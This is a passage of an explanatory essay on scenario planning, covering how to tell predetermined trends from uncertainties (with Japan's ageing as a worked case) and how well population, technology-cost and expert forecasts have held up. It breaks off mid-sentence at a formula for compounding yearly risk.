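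A planner who knows the structure may be able to predict which way a price will move but not how far. When oil cost $120 a barrel, Roxburgh and his colleagues presented a scenario in which it cost $70. When someone asked about $10, they replied that this was unnecessarily radical. Oil soon fell below $50, a larger drop than their scenario had allowed for.

Even the direction of a change can depend on what people want. Shell's planners, for example, expected some oil exporters to produce less when the price rose. Hughes, in a review of the history of scenario methods, argues that Wack could be so certain largely because he assumed that the main actors' motives were known and fixed. Hughes considers this reasonable for a study of one market over a few years, with familiar technologies and few actors. In studies of whole societies over decades, a planner cannot expect technologies or motives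 to stay the same.

### Trends that must continue and trends that cannot

Two of Roxburgh's rules for identifying predetermined outcomes can contradict each other. He defines these outcomes as the inevitable results of past events or of "trends that are already well developed", yet he also includes the reversal of unsustainable trends. If a quantity has grown by 10% a year for thirty years, the trend is well developed, so a planner using his definition might expect it to continue. But exponential growth adds a larger amount each year, which cannot go on forever in a finite world, so the planner might equally call its end inevitable.

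Many writers on scenarios, like Kahn and Wiener, tend to treat outcomes as predetermined when they continue existing trends. The Asian Productivity Organization suggests that interviewers ask people to name the biggest "unstoppable trends" affecting their organisation. The Systems Thinker's (2000) review of Schwartz's book lists technology and cultural change alongside demographics among the known forces already at work.

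Schwartz's later work shows how much the grounds for such claims can differ. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Inevitable Surprises*, he expected an explosion in the number of elderly people, continuing migration to richer countries and the return of a decades-long economic boom. The people who would become elderly were already alive. Migration had strong causes, but it also depended on whom the richer countries would admit. The boom had no comparable mechanism behind it, and Roxburgh warns strategists against this sort of expectation because he thinks economies are fundamentally cyclical.

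When a trend has a long record, the planner needs to find out what keeps it going and whether that cause will last. If a town has grown for thirty years because a factory kept hiring, that record is little reason to expect more growth once the factory announces its closure. Even a sound case that a trend will continue may establish only its direction. The Asian Productivity Organization, for example, takes further advances in technologies that connect people for granted but considers their pace, extent and impact very uncertain. Its manual also reports that workshop groups often choose more predetermined elements than they can justify. A trend with a reliable direction but an unknown speed is easy to choose by mistake.

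Roxburgh proposes testing whether a trend can last by projecting it at least 25 years ahead and asking whether the result is believable. Suppose an industry makes up 8% of a country's economy and its share grows by a tenth each year, to 8.8%, then 9.7%. After 25 years its share would be 87%, and in the twenty-seventh year it would pass 100%, which is impossible. The planner can therefore be sure that this growth will slow down or stop.

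The calculation gives only the latest date by which the share must stop growing. Growth could stop next year at 9% or in fifteen years at 33%, and both would be consistent with the calculation. It also does not show that the share will fall. Roxburgh speaks of reversal, but a trend can level off instead, as a child's growth does. To predict a fall, a planner needs a further reason, such as investors who have borrowed on the assumption that growth will continue and must sell when it stops.

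If the planner does not know exactly where the ceiling is, the date becomes still less certain. The number of years until an exponential trend reaches a ceiling is:

years = ln(ceiling ÷ present level) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the true ceiling is ten times higher than the planner thought, a trend growing by 2% a year will take 116 years longer to reach it. At 10% a year the difference is 24 years, and at 50% it is under six. So a planner who is badly wrong about the ceiling may still have a useful idea of when a very fast trend must end, but almost no idea of when a slow one must.

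In an extreme example recounted by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the demographer Ansley Coale calculated that if the human population grew by 2% a year for 5,000 years, its volume would exceed that of the solar system. At that rate, a population doubles about every 35 years, or more than 140 times over the whole period. Coale's result proves that such growth must end. But it is compatible with another century of growth at 2%, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to build a school.

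Some ceilings can also rise. In 1972 *Limits to Growth*, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model to argue that economic and population growth would run into the physical limits of the planet. Hughes describes how critics objected that the model left technical progress out of some sectors, and that including it would postpone the predicted catastrophes indefinitely, while the researchers accused the critics of unfounded optimism about technology. The two sides disagreed about how fast people can raise the limits. A trend won't reach its ceiling as long as better methods keep raising the ceiling at least as fast as the trend grows. But no invention can raise an industry's share of the economy above 100%, so that ceiling is safe to rely on.

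The two rules conflict less once the planner fixes a horizon. The industry with 8% of the economy must stop growing at its present rate within 27 years. Scenarios that look thirty years ahead should therefore all include the slowdown, though they can differ on when it comes. In scenarios that look ten years ahead, the slowdown may or may not come, so it is a critical uncertainty even though it is inevitable in the long run. Roxburgh was sure that financial services could not keep taking a larger share of the economy forever, but he did not know where the growth would stop. He therefore recommended including at least one scenario in which it stopped sooner rather than later.

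## How planners test which side an element belongs on

A planner who knows what can make an outcome predetermined still needs a way to tell whether a particular outcome qualifies. The usual workshop method, which Wright and Goodwin describe in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, is little help because the team lists predetermined elements and critical uncertainties at the start and only afterwards works out how they influence one another.

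No single author sets out a complete test, but planners can put one together in five steps. Tracing causes comes from Wack, while counting miracles and studying motives come from his team at Shell. The other two steps, stating the claim precisely and splitting it into parts, combine advice from several writers. Japan's ageing is a useful case to try the steps on, because most people would call it predetermined without questioning it. About 29% of people in Japan are 65 or older.

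### Step 1: State an outcome, a date and a tolerance

"Japan is ageing" is too vague to test. A planner can instead test the claim that people aged 65 or over will make up a larger share of Japan's population at the end of 2045 than they do now. This claim includes an outcome and a date, so anyone can later check it against census results.

The planner also needs a tolerance, which is how far the result can differ from the estimate before the decision changes. A company deciding whether to build care homes may need to know only that the share will exceed 30%. A ministry working out pension contributions may need the figure to within one percentage point. The two can classify the same trend differently and both be right. It is best to choose the tolerance before looking at projections, since it is tempting afterwards to pick one that they meet.

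### Step 2: Trace the chain from something that has happened

The planner can note whether each link in the kind of causal chain Wack asked for is an observed fact, a physical or biological process, or a decision people have not yet made.

Everyone who will be 65 or over in Japan at the end of 2045 was born in 1980 or earlier. Those births are on record, and the number of older people in 2045 now depends mainly on survival rates, which change slowly. That number is therefore largely predetermined. Older people's share of the population is less certain because it also depends on how many people will be under 19 at the end of 2045, and none of them has been born yet.

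Wright and Goodwin cite research showing that when each event in a story causes the next, people judge the whole sequence more likely than the separate probabilities justify. Adding detail makes the story more convincing, even though it makes the outcome less likely. If each event in a chain of five has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 59% chance.

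Planners can check the links against history. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*, recommend studying past turning points, including what could have happened but did not. Japan had a baby boom after the Second World War and another in the early 1970s, when children of the first boom were having their own children. A third boom, which a planner in 1990 might have expected around 2000, never came because the women born in the early 1970s had fewer children than their mothers. Paul Schoemaker warns in MIT Sloan Management Review that the past can also mislead planners, because it ties them to old trends and looks more predictable in hindsight than it was.

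### Step 3: List what would have to be true for the outcome to fail

Shell's team rejected its growth scenario because it required three miracles at once. A planner can apply the same test to a claim that something is predetermined by asking what would have to happen for the claim to be wrong.

If Japan has about 39 million people aged 65 or over and 70 million younger people in 2045, the older group will make up 36% of the population. For that share to be only 29%, Japan would need about 25 million more younger people or 10 million fewer older ones. Adding the younger people through births alone would take about 1.3 million births a year from 2027 on top of the present 700,000 or so. Japan last had 2 million births a year in the early 1970s, when it had far more young women. Adding them through immigration alone would take net immigration of about 1.3 million a year, in a country with roughly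 4 million foreign residents. Having 10 million fewer older people would require a catastrophe that killed that many of them and spared the young.

Any one of these would be enough, whereas Shell's growth scenario needed all three of its miracles. Suppose three independent events each have a 10% chance of happening. The chance that all three happen is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, while the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A long list of conditions is therefore reassuring only if several must be met at once for the outcome to fail. Events that share a cause are not independent, so if one war could bring about all three, the planner has found only one miracle. The claim about Japan passes because each route to failure is very unlikely by itself, and a combination of extra births and immigration would still have to supply 25 million people.

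Most people find it hard to think of ways an expected outcome could fail. Wright and Goodwin suggest telling them that the failure has already happened and asking what caused it. They cite a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in which people thought of more causes when they took this perspective. They also suggest that a team take the best and worst results it considers possible, make them more extreme, and ask what could cause them. The team repeats this until it finds the results implausible and can write down why. Wright and Goodwin designed the exercise for an organisation's own objectives, such as profit, but it works as well for the share of older people in Japan.

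The exercise can backfire. In a note to his article, Schoemaker reports that when he asked people why an extreme outcome might occur, they sometimes narrowed their estimates because they did not believe their own reasons. A team therefore learns little from failing to think of a convincing way for an outcome to fail. It should at least ask outsiders to add to the list before anyone judges it.

### Step 4: Look for someone with both the motive and the means to stop it

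An outcome stays open if somebody wants to prevent it and can do so within the horizon. The people of Benares had every reason to stop the flood on the Ganges but couldn't, so the flood was predetermined. If somebody could prevent an outcome but doesn't want to, it holds only as long as that person's interests stay the same, and the planner should record this condition. Shell's expectation that Iran would stop increasing its oil sales depended on such a condition.

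Japan's government would like more births, but decades of spending on families have not reversed the decline. It has much more control over immigration, since it can change the visa rules, but it has shown no wish to admit more than a million people a year. So the claim that the share of older people will rise still holds, but the 36% figure is less certain because an ordinary change in visa policy could move it by a percentage point.

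In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Cynthia Selin advises planners to find out who has a stake in maintaining a supposed certainty and how much control they have over it. How much an actor can do depends on the surrounding institutions. MacKay and Stoyanova (2016), in *Scenario planning with a sociological eye*, argue that actors and structures together rule out some futures and make others possible.

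Wright and Goodwin would start building scenarios from people's motives, because they count self-interest among the few near certainties about the future. Teams usually add motives late, to make finished scenarios more realistic. Wright and Goodwin recommend role play, citing a 2002 study by Green in which students acted out the parties to six conflicts and accurately forecast how the conflicts ended. They also warn that publishing a prediction can change the outcome. If pollsters forecast that a party will win an election, some voters may change their minds and the party may lose. Calling an outcome inevitable can likewise give its opponents a reason to act.

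### Step 5: Separate whether, when and how much

Saylor Academy's *Scenario planning and analysis* defines trends as forces whose direction, and sometimes timing, planners can predict. The definition does not mention size. It is safer to classify direction, timing and size separately, since a trend can have a reliable direction but an unknown speed.

Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, recount interviews with nine senior managers at a company they call Beta Co. One said that new technology could kill the main product by 2005, 2010 or 2015, but nobody knew which. Another expected the business to be fine for ten years and to start declining after fifteen. A third thought it would still be serviceable in twenty years, while a fourth said the company would be gone in ten if it didn't change. They largely agreed that the product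 would decline but disagreed by ten years or more about when. In their eyes, the decline was close to predetermined over twenty years but a critical uncertainty over ten. Wright and colleagues interpret the longer estimates partly as procrastination by people who could see no good alternative. Managers who accept that a change is coming can still use uncertainty about its timing as a reason to wait.

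A planner can estimate the uncertainty in Japan's future share of older people by varying the assumptions behind the projection. If births run a fifth above or below the present level until 2045, the share changes by about one percentage point. An extra 200,000 immigrants a year would lower it by slightly more. If births, migration and survival all differ from expectations in ways that push the share in the same direction, it could be as low as about 33% or as high as about 39%.

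| Part of the claim | Outcome for Japan by the end of 2045 | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | The share of people aged 65 or over is above 29% | Predetermined |
| When | The share rises fastest in the late 2030s, as people born in 1971–74 turn 65 | Predetermined to within a few years |
| How much, for the care-home company | The share is above 30% | Predetermined |
| How much, for the pension ministry | The share is within one point of 36% | Open |

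The table covers only the share. How many of these people will draw a pension in 2045 also depends on the pension age, which parliament can change.

### Schoemaker's trends and uncertainties

Schoemaker's 1995 procedure is quicker. The team chooses a time frame, lists the people and organisations with an interest in the issue, and writes down the basic trends, with a short explanation of how and why each affects the organisation. A trend stays on the list only if everyone taking part agrees that it will continue throughout the period. If anyone disagrees, the team moves it to the key uncertainties and writes down a few possible outcomes for each one.

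The team then checks how the items affect one another. It compares the uncertainties in pairs and notes whether an outcome of one makes an outcome of the other more likely, less likely or impossible. For each draft scenario, it asks whether the trends are compatible over the chosen period and whether the outcomes can occur together. It also asks whether any powerful party would dislike its position and be able to change it, because such a scenario would soon turn into a different one.

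These checks matter because a single variable never changes on its own in the real world, a point Chermack and Coons found in Wack's papers, according to Futurescreening. In Japan, an older population needs more care workers, and a shortage may push the government to admit more immigrants. Most immigrants are young, so their arrival would slightly slow the rise in the share of older people. A team that put ageing and immigration on separate lists without comparing them would miss this connection.

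### How the horizon changes the answer

Van der Heijden drew a diagram in which the predictable part of the future shrinks and the uncertain part grows as the planning horizon lengthens. In the near term, most things are predictable, and a forecast is the right tool. Very far ahead, almost everything is uncertain, and planners can only hope. Scenarios are useful in between, where planners face a substantial amount of both predictability and uncertainty.

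This shape arises partly because errors build up as causes interact, and partly because people will act on knowledge nobody has yet. Wright and Goodwin borrow an example from the writer Nassim Taleb, who imagines a medieval scholar trying to forecast our time. The scholar would have to foresee electricity and the aeroplane, but anyone who understood these well enough to predict them could start building them. Wright and Goodwin think the scholar could still have made general forecasts, because inventions tend to serve lasting human needs such as warmth and safety. They give no way of telling which need would be met first or how, so their argument supports only very broad claims.

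Van der Heijden's diagram has no dates on it, and different elements become unpredictable at very different speeds. The number of 70-year-olds in Japan in 2045 is easier to predict than the value of the yen next month. The diagram fits claims about the state of the world on a given date. However, a claim that something will have happened by a given date can only become more likely as the date moves further away. Nobody can say whether a particular 80-year-old man will die this year, but he will certainly have died within fifty years.

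### What stays the same across finished scenarios

Planners can also look for predetermined elements once the scenarios are finished. Selin suggests checking for anything that holds steady in all of them. If water is scarce in every scenario, whoever wins the elections and whatever happens to trade, a strategy has to cope with scarce water. This check can reveal elements that nobody listed at the start.

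The test is also circular, because whatever the writers never thought of varying will be the same in every scenario. If a team uses one population projection in all four of its scenarios for Japan, the share of older people will be 36% in each, but only because the scenarios share that projection.

Chermack and colleagues summarise a case at NASA from a study by González and Heracleous. In 2005 the new director of the Johnson Space Center, which runs NASA's human spaceflight, asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for private and foreign space companies. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected these scenarios and wrote their own, which kept their traditional assumptions. Anyone looking for elements common to all the leaders' scenarios could easily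 have concluded that the centre's dominance was predetermined. In May 2020, well within the strategy's twenty years, a capsule built and operated by the private company SpaceX carried two NASA astronauts into orbit.

A planner can test each constant by trying to write a scenario in which it changes. If that requires several extremely unlikely events, the constant can be treated as predetermined. If it requires only an ordinary decision by a company or a government, the constant is an uncertainty that the writers overlooked.

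### Agreement and disagreement within the team

Schoemaker's rule gives every team member a veto. This is an easy way to catch weak claims, because one person who knows of an exception can keep a trend off the list. Selin also reports that what seems inevitable to one member often looks uncertain to another. But the rule takes any disagreement as proof that an outcome is uncertain, and people can disagree because some of them have not seen the facts. If only one of two officials in Benares has read the gauges upstream, they may disagree about a flood that is already on its way. The team therefore needs to find out why its members disagree. Bradfield and colleagues observe that people who disagree about future changes often disagree about past ones too, so asking both sides to explain an earlier turning point may show where their assumptions differ.

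Agreement within a team is weaker evidence than it looks, since its members can share a blind spot. Wright and colleagues mention a study of Scottish knitwear firms. The firms made less than 5% of the world's knitwear, but when their managers were asked to name serious competitors, they named almost only other Scottish firms.

Experts can also agree to treat something as settled because it makes their work easier. *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty* (Van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster, 2007) reports on fieldwork among professional futurists at Dutch government planning agencies between 2001 and 2005. In one conversation, the futurists admitted how little they knew about certain effects on health and ecosystems. One of them proposed relying on the norm that European policymakers had set. A colleague objected that this was hiding behind the norm. The first agreed, but called it practical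 and said it had removed a very large uncertainty. Van Asselt and colleagues call this the "construction of solidity", which means turning an uncertainty into a firm building block for the rest of the study. The norm was a decision about what to tolerate, so it gave no information about how large the effects would be.

Scenario planners usually address this problem by inviting outsiders with contrary views, whom they call "remarkable people". Wright and Goodwin think this probably helps but note that nobody has evaluated it properly. They also found no empirical evidence that research between workshops improves the result, although practitioners recommend it. The case for checking a claim against records therefore rests on common sense and on examples such as the Dutch one.

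### Objections to the sorting

In *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, Postma and Liebl (2005) object to the requirements that a scenario be causal and consistent. They argue that a trend and its countertrend can occur at the same time, and that the standard method handles this badly. For example, a government may campaign against immigration while issuing more work visas. A team that considers this combination inconsistent will remove it from its scenarios, even though it happens. Postma and Liebl propose several alternatives, including deliberately inconsistent scenarios.

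Postma and Liebl's criticism matters because planners often call an outcome predetermined after ruling out the alternatives as impossible combinations, as Shell's team did with some of its questions about oil. Stating outcomes precisely removes part of the problem. For example, politicians can speak with more hostility about immigration while officials issue more visas. Planners should therefore rule out a combination only if it breaks a physical limit or an arithmetical identity, not because two trends seem to point in opposite directions. Postma and Liebl also say that the method copes poorly with trends nobody has thought of, and precise wording doesn't help with those.

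Wright and Goodwin also point out that scenario writers, because they work forward from present causes, leave out events that have no visible cause in the present. In workshops that one of the two ran, employees of a British defence company sometimes proposed meteor strikes or alien invasions, which the method has no place for. It leaves out more ordinary surprises, such as a major industrial accident, for the same reason. Wright and Goodwin suggest keeping a separate list of such events and preparing for them through flexibility, diversification and insurance. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) adapted the method so that risk assessors would come to expect surprises, and showed in a controlled experiment that the adaptation works. But someone can expect a surprise without knowing which supposed certainty it will upset. Every claim that an outcome is predetermined therefore depends on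 the unstated assumption that nothing from outside the chain of causes will interrupt it.

Planners may also consider too few kinds of cause. Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method*, find that the standard method concentrates on what Aristotle called the efficient cause, which is what starts a change. Aristotle also asked what a thing is made of, what form it has and what purpose it serves. A builder is the efficient cause of a house, but the house also needs bricks, a plan and somebody who wants to live in it. In the five steps, tracing a chain from an event mostly finds efficient causes, and asking about motives brings in purpose. A planner who stops after the second step may not notice that an outcome depends on people continuing to want it.

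A team has to decide whether each element will be the same in all its scenarios or differ between them, even though certainty is a matter of degree. This leads to another objection, that any line between predetermined and uncertain is arbitrary. Putting a probability on each element would not avoid the choice. Wright and Goodwin point out that rare or unique events have no past cases against which to check whether someone's probabilities are reliable, so a line at 95% would be no less arbitrary. Tying the line to a tolerance at least gives the team a reason for where it falls. The care-home company and the pension ministry draw it in different places because they have different decisions to make.

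The distinction between predetermined and uncertain elements holds up where an outsider can check both the starting event and the links that follow from it. For Japan's older population, someone who distrusts the planners can look up how many people were born by 1980. The more sceptical view, that "predetermined" only describes what a group believes, is fair for NASA's leaders in 2006 and the Dutch futurists' norm but fits Japan much less well. If a team can point only to its own agreement, it should treat the element as uncertain until someone finds a starting event that outsiders can check.

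## How well supposedly settled trends have been forecast

The United Nations has projected the world's population since 1951, so researchers can compare many of its projections with what happened. Others have scored extrapolations of technology costs and predictions that experts said were certain. The results range from errors of 1% or 2% to "sure things" that failed to happen more than a quarter of the time.

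### The world total

Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares UN reports from 1968 onwards with the latest estimates. Most of the projected world totals were within 1% or 2% of those estimates, and none was off by more than 5%, even three or four decades ahead. The 1968 report, for example, projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, and the current estimate is 4.44 billion. Projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10%.

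Total population is easy to forecast because populations turn over slowly. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that most people alive today will still be alive in three or four decades. A forecast with a small percentage error is therefore less impressive than it looks. If a population grows from 4 billion to 5 billion and the forecast was 5.1 billion, the total is only 2% too high, but the growth is 10% too high. The second figure is more useful to a planner estimating how much extra food or housing the world will need.

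The National Academies also found that every past population projection they examined for 2000 was too high. Demographers, like members of a scenario team, can all overlook the same thing.

### Births, deaths and age groups

Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, compared twelve sets of UN projections made between 1951 and 1988 with data for 1950 to 1990. He used the medium variant, which most users take as the best guess. The table shows the average size of the error in the world's yearly rates, in percentage points.

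| Years ahead | Birth rate | Death rate | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 5–10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 10–15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 15–20 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

An error of 0.28 percentage points equals 2.8 births a year per 1,000 people. The world's birth rate was then roughly 30 per 1,000, so demographers' forecasts of it for 15 to 20 years ahead were typically off by about a tenth.

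An error in forecasting births hardly shows in the total population at first. If a country of 100 million people has 10 million births over five years but its planners expected 11 million, their forecast of the total is only 1% too high, while their forecast of children under five is 10% too high. The error matters much more to a ministry that builds primary schools than to one that forecasts electricity demand.

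Errors can also cancel out. Our World in Data notes that in Europe the UN often projected too many children and too few old people, so its projection of the total population was more accurate than its projections for either group.

Keilman found that deaths were about as hard to forecast as births, which surprised him because everyone dies exactly once. He attributes this to poor records in Africa and Asia. Where records were good, births were harder to forecast than deaths. In Northern America, for example, the average error was 0.30 percentage points for the birth rate and 0.06 for the death rate.

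Even forecasts of people who have already been born can be badly wrong. Keilman reports that when industrialised countries forecast their own populations 15 years ahead, it was not uncommon for them to expect up to 30% too many children under five and at least 15% too few women aged 85 or over. The children had not yet been conceived, but the women were already at least 70, so forecasters knew roughly how many there were. They underestimated how many would survive. If forecasters expect half of 70-year-old women to reach 85 and 60% do, their forecast is 17% too low. The same mistake matters less for forecasts of Japan's over-65s as a whole, because most people now in their forties and fifties will reach 65 either way.

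Life expectancy does not always rise either. In the Soviet Union, it stagnated between 1970 and 1985, and for men it fell. The UN had not expected this and forecast too many people aged 65 or over.

Some of the largest errors were already in the starting figures. China's 1953 census led the UN to add 100 million people to its figure for the country. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people when officials had expected 123 million. Wack's warning about badly observed facts applies here, since correct arithmetic does not remove an error in the starting count.

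Keilman concludes that the UN's projections became more accurate over time, partly because the data improved. As he acknowledges in a note, the comparison is somewhat biased toward the newer projections. He could check those that started from 1985 only up to 1990, whereas errors in those from the 1950s had decades to grow. He also calls the UN's projections "surprise-free", Kahn and Wiener's term, because they assume steady social and economic development. Their high and low variants allowed for different birth rates but not different death rates, so the range between them understated the uncertainty.

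### The date of peak population

In 2019 the UN expected the world's population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing slowly. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. The population forecast fell by only about 5%, but the expected peak became at least fifteen years earlier.

The date of the peak is so sensitive because growth is very slow near it. Suppose the growth rate falls in a straight line from 0.9% a year in 2022 to zero in 2085. The rate then drops by about 0.014 percentage points each year, so growth that is 0.2 points lower than expected throughout would bring the peak 14 years earlier. Keilman found an average error of 0.2 points in forecasts only five to ten years ahead.

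endtropy, in *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*, quotes the UN's own warning that long-term projections from different institutions can vary significantly. The UN, the Wittgenstein Center and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation all carry each age group forward in the same way. They can still disagree because they start from different data and make different assumptions about future births, deaths and migration.

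A planner can therefore treat the approximate size of the world's population in twenty years as predetermined, but should treat the date of the peak as uncertain. Claims about the peak need particular care because they are easily confused with population forecasts in general, which have a good record.

### How Farmer and Lafond tested technological trends

Technology has no equivalent of a birth register, so people who call its progress predetermined usually point to a long trend. The best known is Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well people could have forecast such trends from past data alone.

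One study examined cost or price records for 66 technologies, including solar panels, chemicals, televisions and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The declines ranged from about 1% a year for carbon black, a powder used in tyres, to almost 40% for transistors and well over 50% for DNA sequencing.

For each technology, they picked a past date and used only the six most recent years of costs available then. They extended the average yearly change forward and compared the result with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, covering every possible starting year and horizons of up to twenty years.

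In their simplest model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change in y), and n is the shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures their typical size. In this model, shocks accumulate. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20%, the price resumes its fall from the new, higher level instead of returning to its old trend line.

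If the planner knows K and estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the expected squared error t years ahead is:

expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

The t inside the brackets comes from unforeseeable future shocks, and the t²/m comes from the planner's imperfect estimate of the drift. An error in the estimated growth rate adds to the forecast error every year, so the second term grows faster. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that most of the error comes from not knowing the true growth rate.

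Farmer and Lafond found that the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as this simplest model implies. Farmer and Lafond could match the larger errors by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next, so that bad years tend to cluster. They conclude that long-term trends in technology are consistent enough to forecast, provided the forecast includes a range.

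The conclusion applies to technologies that did get cheaper, because Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which ones to keep. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A planner in the 1960s could not have known that it would be dropped. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

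### Direction, size and timing

Suppose a planner has ten years of data on a quantity that has grown by a factor of four a year. The yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, so the quantity grows by a factor of about 6.6 in a typical good year and about 2.4 in a typical bad one. The central forecast two years ahead is 4 × 4, or 16 times the present level. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is 0.5² × (2 + 2²/10) = 0.6. Its square root, 0.77, corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 above or below the central forecast.

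| Horizon | Central forecast | One standard deviation either way | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16 times | a factor of 2.2 | 7 to 35 times |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | a factor of 3.9 | 260 to 4,000 times |

If the model is right, the outcome has about a two-in-three chance of falling within the range. The quantity will almost certainly rise over five years, since it would end below its present level only if the forecast missed by five standard deviations. How much it will rise is very uncertain, because the top of the five-year range is about fifteen times the bottom.

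The timing is more predictable than the size. At this speed, a factor of 3.9 is only about one year's growth, so the quantity would probably reach 1,024 times its present level between four and six years from now. For slow trends, the size is more predictable than the timing. Farmer and Lafond forecast solar panel prices from 33 years of data, in which prices had fallen by about 10% a year. Their central forecast for 2030 was about 15 cents a watt, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a factor of about 2.8 either way. That factor is smaller than the 3.9 in the invented example, but it amounts to ten years of progress at the usual rate. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

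The ranges in the table are probably too narrow. If shocks carry over from year to year as strongly as Farmer and Lafond estimate, the factor rises from 2.2 to 2.5 after two years and from 3.9 to 5.9 after five. A planner who estimates K from the same ten years must also multiply the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 9/7 here.

Faster trends also tend to be less steady. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. A technology that improved fourfold each year would then have a K of about 1.07, twice the figure in the example. This is an extrapolation, since none of the technologies improved that fast, but it suggests that planners should not expect a very fast trend to be smooth.

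### When a trend breaks: processor clock speeds

The formula uses a constant drift, so it leaves out structural breaks, in which a trend lastingly speeds up, slows down or stops. Several of the technologies had such breaks, and the errors Farmer and Lafond measured include their effects. Their wider ranges therefore allow for typical breaks, but a planner cannot use them to tell whether a particular trend is about to end.

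Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, is a good example. Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and one that ran at 3,800 megahertz in late 2004, an increase of about 40% a year. Extending that trend for another ten years would have produced a forecast of about 113,000 megahertz, but Intel's fastest mainstream desktop processors ran at about 4,400 megahertz in 2014.

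If K had been 0.2, the simple formula would have given a standard deviation of 0.83 for this forecast. The actual error was 3.2, almost four standard deviations. The model would produce an error that large less than once in 5,000 forecasts, so a planner who trusted it would have ruled out what happened.

Clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips would have overheated. Each time engineers made transistors smaller, they had also been able to lower the voltage, which kept the heat under control while the clock ran faster. By about 2005 they could not lower the voltage much further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Heat was already a problem by then, so a planner could have learned of the danger by asking engineers what kept clock speeds rising, but not from the price and speed records alone.

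Moore's law in its original form continued, because the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helped with work that a programmer could divide into parts but did much less for a program that had to run one step at a time. The forecast "computers will keep getting faster" could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on the program. It needed to name the quantity being forecast, as the first of the five steps requires.

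Checking a trend forecast against a second method may not reveal its errors. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is one alternative to extending a trend over time. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods on past data. When one forecast was too high or too low, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them adds little evidence that either is right, because both depend on the past relationship continuing.

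### How often experts' certainties fail

Many claims that an outcome is predetermined rest on an expert's word rather than on a birth register or a cost record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how reliable such statements are over nearly twenty years and described the project in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

He recruited 284 people who, as the Journal of Accountancy puts it, made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the book, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

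According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, he collected 82,361 predictions from experts. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they called sure things did not. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when the experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

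Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the experts struggled to forecast more accurately than specialists from other fields or simple extrapolation, but that the study never showed them to be no better than chance. They therefore reject the Journal of Accountancy's claim that the forecasts were no more accurate than those of dart-throwing monkeys.

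Tetlock asked about elections and economic growth, where informed people disagree. His questions did not cover outcomes that follow from events already recorded, such as how old today's 60-year-olds will be in ten years. The 27% figure is therefore a fair warning about confident political and economic judgements, but it overstates the risk of error in claims based on recorded events.

### Slow-moving outcomes over 25 years

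Tetlock and colleagues' later article comes closer to what scenario planners do, because it deals with things that rarely change. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

Forecasters were usually right when they predicted that a country would not declare itself a nuclear power. When they put the chance below 50%, specialists were wrong in 2% of cases and non-specialists in 4%. When they put it above 50%, specialists were wrong in 23% of cases and non-specialists in 45%. Expertise helped most in identifying the few countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers.

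Borders were harder to forecast. Nine of the 40 borders and possible secessions on Tetlock's list had changed after 25 years. Forecasters who put the chance of change below 50% were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and specialists did no better than anyone else. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock had also picked countries where change was conceivable, so their borders were less stable than average.

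People often underestimate how a small yearly risk adds up. If an event has the same probability f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

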